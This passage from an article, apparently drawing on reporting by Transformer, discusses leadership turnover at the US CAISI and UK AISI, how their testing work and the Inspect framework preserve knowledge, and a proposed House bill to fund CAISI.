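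The institutes lost less knowledge than their leadership changes might suggest. CAISI had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer that testing continued much as before. Experienced staff below the director presumably kept it going. AISI has also built some of its knowledge into its testing framework, Inspect, which several other national institutes use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. New staff can run the same tests after the people who wrote them leave, although they may not know why those people rejected other designs.

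Leaders' relationships are harder to hand over. Each new CAISI director has had to rebuild trust with developers, other agencies and the White House, and Fall had about three months to do it. In March 2026, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, recommended giving CAISI more money and protecting its mission from "political turnover". The Commerce Department dropped Burns about three weeks later.

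A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer suggested that the added stability might help CAISI attract people. It probably would, since a researcher considering a year there could at least expect the centre to keep its functions. But the law would not stop a White House from rejecting a director because of where they used to work, and a company researcher considering the job would still have to plan for that.
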